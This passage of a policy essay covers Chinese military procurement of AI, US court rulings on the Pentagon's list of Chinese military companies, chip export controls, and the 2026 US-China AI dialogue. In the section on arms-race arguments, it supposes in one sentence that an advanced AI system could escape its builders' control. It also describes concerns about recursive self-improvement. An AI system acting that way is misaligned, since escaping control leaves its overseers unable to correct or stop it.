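Both studies leave out classified purchases, so they probably miss some of the most sensitive work. Purchasing records also omit help that never goes through a tender, such as shared data or informal favours. In the study of contract awards, a set of notices from early 2023 is missing, and just over a quarter of the rest give no value. The label "nontraditional" depends on what companies publish about themselves, and the study acknowledges that many of these vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. For example, iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new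 ownership. A firm's appearance in these records is therefore good evidence that it has sold to the PLA, but its absence proves little.

### Should Washington treat all Chinese firms alike?

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Yale Law School and the think tank New America, considers it far too broad to treat every Chinese firm as an arm of the military. In 2018 she and Lorand Laskai argued for a "small yard, high fence" policy, with strict protection for a few sensitive technologies and openness for the rest.

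CSET's figures mostly support her, since even 3,789 bidders are a tiny fraction of the millions of companies in China. But the figures also show that a selective policy is harder to carry out. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and many develop dual-use technology, so an investor cannot avoid PLA suppliers just by avoiding the big state-owned arms makers.

Sam Bresnick, who worked on both studies, thinks Washington is moving toward blunt measures. "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy," he said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. He and his co-authors on the contracts study want restrictions based on evidence, so that harmless work with Chinese partners can continue.

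Ford could accept all of these numbers, since his argument never depended on how many firms have PLA contracts. But when the US government penalises a particular company, it has to give reasons that fit the law it is using, and several Chinese companies have challenged those reasons in court.

### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

In November 2020, less than three months after Rogin's column, Trump issued an executive order that did much of what Rogin wanted. It barred Americans from buying shares in any company the Pentagon listed as a "Communist Chinese military company", and a later amendment required them to sell the shares they already held. On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, without explanation.

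When Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon had to produce its reasons, which filled two pages. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), they rested on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The first was that the company planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considers essential to modern military operations. The second was that its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from a ministry that helps manage civil-military fusion.

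The judge found three problems:

- The memo did not explain the decision. It misquoted the statute, stated the two facts and announced that Xiaomi met the criteria, with no reasoning in between.
- Xiaomi did not fit the legal definition. Government lawyers argued that a firm could be "affiliated with" the military if it shared a common purpose with it. The judge read the phrase to require effective control or common ownership, much as the Pentagon's own regulations do. Xiaomi's founders and board controlled the company.
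- The evidence was too weak. Xiaomi's main competitors also sell phones with 5G and AI features, and the judge worried that the Pentagon could use the same logic to list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the head of an infant formula company.

By then Xiaomi had lost about $10 billion in market value, and the index provider FTSE Russell had decided to drop the company's shares. FTSE Russell's decision shows how quickly an index provider will act on a government claim, even when the government has little evidence for it.

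The court blocked the restrictions on 12 March 2021. In May the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, as the law firm Wiley reported in *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). The ruling was preliminary, and the judge did not investigate whether Xiaomi had ever worked with the PLA. But he rejected the idea that a company is military just because it makes dual-use technology, and anyone who treats all Chinese technology firms as threats relies on some version of that idea.

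### Later rulings on the successor list

Congress had already created a replacement, usually called the 1260H list after its section of the 2021 defence act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) recounts how Congress widened it. The list covers contributors to civil-military fusion as well as firms with direct military ties. Since December 2024 it has also covered firms "affiliated with" the PLA, which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association". That is much closer to the reading that government lawyers had failed to persuade the judge in Xiaomi's case to accept. The penalties also differ. A listed firm loses access to Pentagon contracts and some other federal money, but the list does not itself stop Americans from buying its shares, which the Treasury restricts through a separate list.

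The Pentagon used its wider powers in June 2026 to make 65 additions to its list, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and it also made ten removals, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In October a federal judge in California blocked a related ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The order does not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

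In 2025 the Pentagon won two cases that seemed to mark a change from the Xiaomi case. A district court upheld its listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in July and its listing of DJI, the dominant maker of consumer drones, in September. Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 both won at least part of what they wanted.

Garcia (2026) wrote for an appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon could reasonably conclude that DJI received state assistance. A Chinese planning agency had named DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that come with that status. DJI alleged that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status, but the judges said the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

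Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of this point, and the district court had supplied its own reasons instead. The appeals court sent the question back for the lower court to review the classified version. The reasoning that survived the appeal therefore shows that DJI benefits from Chinese industrial policy, but not how it helps the PLA. The Pentagon relisted DJI in June 2026 on further grounds, including an affiliation with the People's Armed Police, but the judges said it was unclear whether the facts supported the new reasons.

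Hesai won its appeal four days later on a different point. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final. The Constitution required this because the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain federal contracts. DJI had lost on a similar complaint because it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI leads its market. The court did not rule on the evidence against Hesai, and it left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

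The Pentagon's worst mistakes came to light in the case of WuXi AppTec, which researches and manufactures drugs for other companies. An internal Pentagon report claimed that a fund run by a Chinese state aerospace company owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but the report's sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

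The same report said that WuXi had conducted studies with universities supervised by China's defence science agency, and another with a PLA hospital. The Chinese records listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as an outside laboratory, while others, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, had applied to run the studies. The University of Michigan had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that, by the report's logic, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company. It suspended the listing on 7 August 2026 while the case continues.

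Judges defer heavily to the government on national security, so it is unusual for the government to lose like this. A bad explanation does not prove a company innocent, however, and the Pentagon may have better evidence that it keeps secret, as it says it does about DJI. Still, neither the Xiaomi memo nor the WuXi report cited a sale to the PLA, although CSET's researchers found thousands of contract notices in public sources. McFaul and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors in their data faced no American sanctions. This may be partly because the 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States, and many small PLA suppliers probably do not. An investor who used the list to avoid funding the PLA, as Rogin wants Americans to be able to do, would miss many companies with published military contracts.

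## Whether his view of China leads to an AI arms race or allows cooperation on safety

Rogin appears to have said little in public about artificial intelligence. In his 2021 interview with Dan Senor, he said the United States should compete with China abroad in AI and make more semiconductors at home. That was more than a year before the Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced AI chips, in 2022. He has no known statement on those restrictions or on AI safety talks with Beijing, so he can't be counted for or against either. Some people who reason about AI from premises like his conclude that the United States has to race.

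### From distrust to an arms race

The argument usually starts from Rogin's own beliefs that the Party uses Chinese companies to strengthen the PLA and that it took advantage of American openness to do so. If advanced AI is useful to an army, it follows fairly directly that Americans should not sell China the chips needed to build it. Someone can accept all of this without having an opinion about AI safety.

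People who see AI as a race think that falling behind would endanger the country, so slowing down for safety looks reckless to them. Distrust of Beijing leads to this view only if one also believes that no agreement with Beijing could make both countries safer. Distrust alone doesn't justify that belief, because governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each is better off keeping it, or if each can catch the other cheating. For example, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after they nearly went to war over Cuba.

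The race argument also assumes that losing to China is more dangerous than the technology itself. If an advanced system could escape its builders' control, building it first would not protect the winner.

Rogin's other positions show that a hawk does not have to accept these further premises. He does not want a cold war, and he would rather repair the World Health Organization than abandon it. But we cannot infer from either position what he would say about an AI agreement.

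### Chip sales and the November 2026 rule

Premises like Rogin's most clearly support restricting chip sales to China, yet US policy on those sales has swung back and forth. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A hawkish reply in The Free Press (2025) that month cited procurement records in which the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. It also cited the guilty plea of Cadence Design Systems, an American firm whose chip design technology had ended up powering the Chinese military's simulations of hypersonic missiles.

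In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The article partly defended Trump, arguing that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being close and that progress in AI seemed to have levelled off. Later developments have weakened that premise. By May 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted, models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

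The administration had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but a later Brookings article reported that none had been sold to them by mid-May because Beijing objected. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders" in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese developers could also rent American computing power. A company that could not import a chip could use the same chip over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office released a rule to stop this. The office said in its announcement (BIS 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

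According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November.

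It came in the same month that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an alleged affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. US security services suspect the Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets or national security had been harmed. Whether or not the allegations are true, the episode exposed weak enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export control office. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November.

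In a *Foreign Policy* analysis, *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) called the new rules the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes, but thought significant ones remained.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

The United States has several times as much computing power for AI as China. Rhodium's note estimates how that lead might change under two policies. Under the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. Under the second, Washington enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the H200 licences.

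| | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement widens the American lead in every case, but how much depends on how well Chinese factories do. If they do badly, strict enforcement would leave the United States with 17 times China's computing power instead of five times, and if they do well, five times instead of three. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies. These are projections, and they measure chips rather than what anyone builds with them.

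Evidence about the models themselves is less favourable to supporters of the controls. CSET's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) summarises a July 2026 Washington Post report that Chinese models were narrowing the gap with the best American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

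But a narrowing gap is poor evidence that controls don't work, because the controls were never tight. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* points out that DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous in early 2025 on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in data centres outside China. Nobody outside the trade seems to know how many chips smugglers have moved. Senators asked Huang about this at a hearing on 3 December, and McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, treats the number as an open question.

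Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the more confident defenders of the controls. He argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there were signs the controls were working, and dismissed Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in making chips. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Huang's company wanted to sell to China and McGuire worked on technology in Biden's National Security Council while the controls were being built up. Bessent, who has access to intelligence that neither of them can publish but also has a policy to defend, says China is "probably many years behind" in chips.

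Opponents of tight controls have a different argument, according to the Asia Society. They say it would be better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software than to push them toward Huawei's chips. Beijing's reaction to the H200 weakens this argument. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the American chip, so it already sees the danger of depending on it and is apparently willing to give something up to avoid that dependence. The argument is stronger for rented computing power, which Chinese companies did want.

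The export controls have probably denied Chinese developers a good deal of computing power, and would deny them more if Washington enforced the controls. It is uncertain how far this has set back Chinese AI, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't resolve the question, because the US government was loosening the rules for much of that time.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and a fourth meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. If distrust ruled out cooperation on AI, these meetings should have produced nothing on the subject.

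CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI and chips at the Beijing summit in May "surprisingly muted", even though Huang had joined the American delegation at the last minute. China announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date, and the United States had issued no similar statement when the CSIS article appeared. But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the start of joint institutions one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

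The planned September meeting went ahead in Washington, and this time AI was prominent. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls out of that discussion. Xi's state visit began three days later. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, China through Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

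The U.S.-China agreement to discuss AI was modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

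Bessent explained the thinking in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, and said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the session of the new AI dialogue planned for November took place.

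The Shenzhen meeting took place on the day the new chip rule came into force, and Bessent helped bring about both. His department helped write the rule, and according to Rhodium he had pressed Commerce to act against Megaspeed. He also proposed the alert system. He told CNBC that America's lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said in the same interview that keeping humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

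The meetings in September and November refute the claim that a government can't restrict China's access to chips and talk to it about AI safety at the same time. But neither government gave up anything valuable, and agreements that require no sacrifice are easy to reach with almost anyone. It is still unclear whether Beijing or Washington would accept a limit that meant giving up something valuable.

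### Hawks, bargainers and cooperation without trust

Hawks who reject an AI truce expect Beijing to cheat. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) illustrates their case by claiming that Chinese developers closed the gap "at the behest of" the Party, with its help, and often by "highly suspicious means". Anyone who believes this will expect a joint pause to bind only the Americans. That fear is reasonable if nobody can verify the pause. It is a much weaker objection to an alert channel, because China would not get ahead by ignoring a warning about a dangerous model.

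Others want to tighten chip controls first and slow AI development afterwards. Rhodium attributes a version of this view to the AI company Anthropic and to many technology hawks. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human help. Rhodium says the full form, with no human involvement, is not yet possible but may be near. The argument is that if recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify slowing American labs, the United States can accept that slowdown only if China slows down too, and chip controls are a way to slow China without its consent.

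Controls might also give Beijing a reason to bargain, since a deal could lift them. This would work only if China wanted the chips and Washington were willing to trade them, and both are doubtful at present. Beijing turned down the H200, and Bessent's team kept chips out of the negotiations in September. Chatham House also doubts that controls are the best thing to bargain with. This argument also conflicts with using controls to hold China back while the United States slows down, because lifting them in a deal would remove that protection.

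The case for cooperating without trust rests on dangers that neither country can avoid by winning the AI race. Carnegie's article supported putting AI on the agenda in Beijing, while granting that some scepticism about official talks is warranted. It predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones at hacking, and noted that criminals anywhere can misuse a model, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. On this view, Beijing would cooperate out of self-interest, so Washington would not need to think well of the Party.

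That depends on whether the Party sees the danger too. The September agreement is some evidence that it does, since Xinhua told its readers that the dialogue would cover AI's risks as well as its benefits, and that there would be a channel for incidents.

A hawk could answer that talking about risk is easy, and that it helps Beijing if it persuades Americans to slow down. That is possible, but the bigger weakness of a dialogue is that it does not commit either government to holding back. China's leaders could take the danger seriously and still decide that the safest course is to develop advanced AI first.

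### Who benefits from the China threat?

Critics of the AI industry suspect that American companies talk about China to avoid regulation at home. Any safety rule takes time to follow, so a company that dislikes one can say that the delay will help China. Trump made much the same argument when he explained his reluctance about guardrails.

In the Futurism article *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) criticizes politicians of both parties more broadly. He thinks the vague phrase "national security" hides the chip controls' real purpose of protecting an economic order run by the United States. Economic motives surely play a part, but the PLA's purchasing notices show that it wants AI from commercial suppliers, so the security concern is not just a pretext.

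The companies also disagree about China. Nvidia, which had billions of dollars in possible sales at stake, played down the military danger. Anthropic stresses the danger and, according to Rhodium, supports controls together with limits on its own pace. Such controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so Anthropic stands to benefit from them. If a company cites China when it opposes a safety rule, but would still object if its Chinese rivals had to follow the same rule, China is probably not its reason.

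### How much trust each measure needs

The measures under discussion for cooperation with China differ greatly in how much one side could gain by cheating and how easily the other would find out, but people argue about "cooperation" as if it were one thing.

| Measure | What a government could gain by cheating | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Little, beyond hiding an embarrassment | That someone answers, and that the message is genuine |
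| Warnings about criminals or terrorists using AI | Little, since both countries are targets | Whether the warning is accurate |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Some, by learning without teaching | Very little, since each side can judge what it receives |
| Human control of major military action | A faster response in a war | How secret military software works |
| Agreed limits on AI development | Possibly a decisive lead | Chips, data centres and what runs on them |

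A hotline needs very little trust, so it is most useful between governments that don't trust each other. It can still fail if an official hesitates to report an accident that would reveal a secret project, or if a false message causes a panic. Warnings about criminals carry a similar risk, because a useful warning may reveal how a spy agency got the information. Both governments can manage this risk by choosing what to send.

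The promise about military decisions is much harder to check than it looks. Someone with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation still counts as "involved", and satellites can't show whether that person had time to think. Each government has a reason to keep the promise anyway, since neither wants software to start a war by mistake. But that reason may weaken in a crisis if commanders think the other side's machines are faster.

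The hawks' distrust matters most for agreed limits on development. If a few months' lead could be decisive, both governments would be strongly tempted to cheat, and neither could rely on the other's word. They would need to count advanced chips and know roughly what the large data centres were doing with them. Smuggling is therefore a problem for people on both sides of this argument, because as long as Washington doesn't know how many American chips are in China, it can neither be sure that its controls are working nor check a Chinese promise to stay under a limit.
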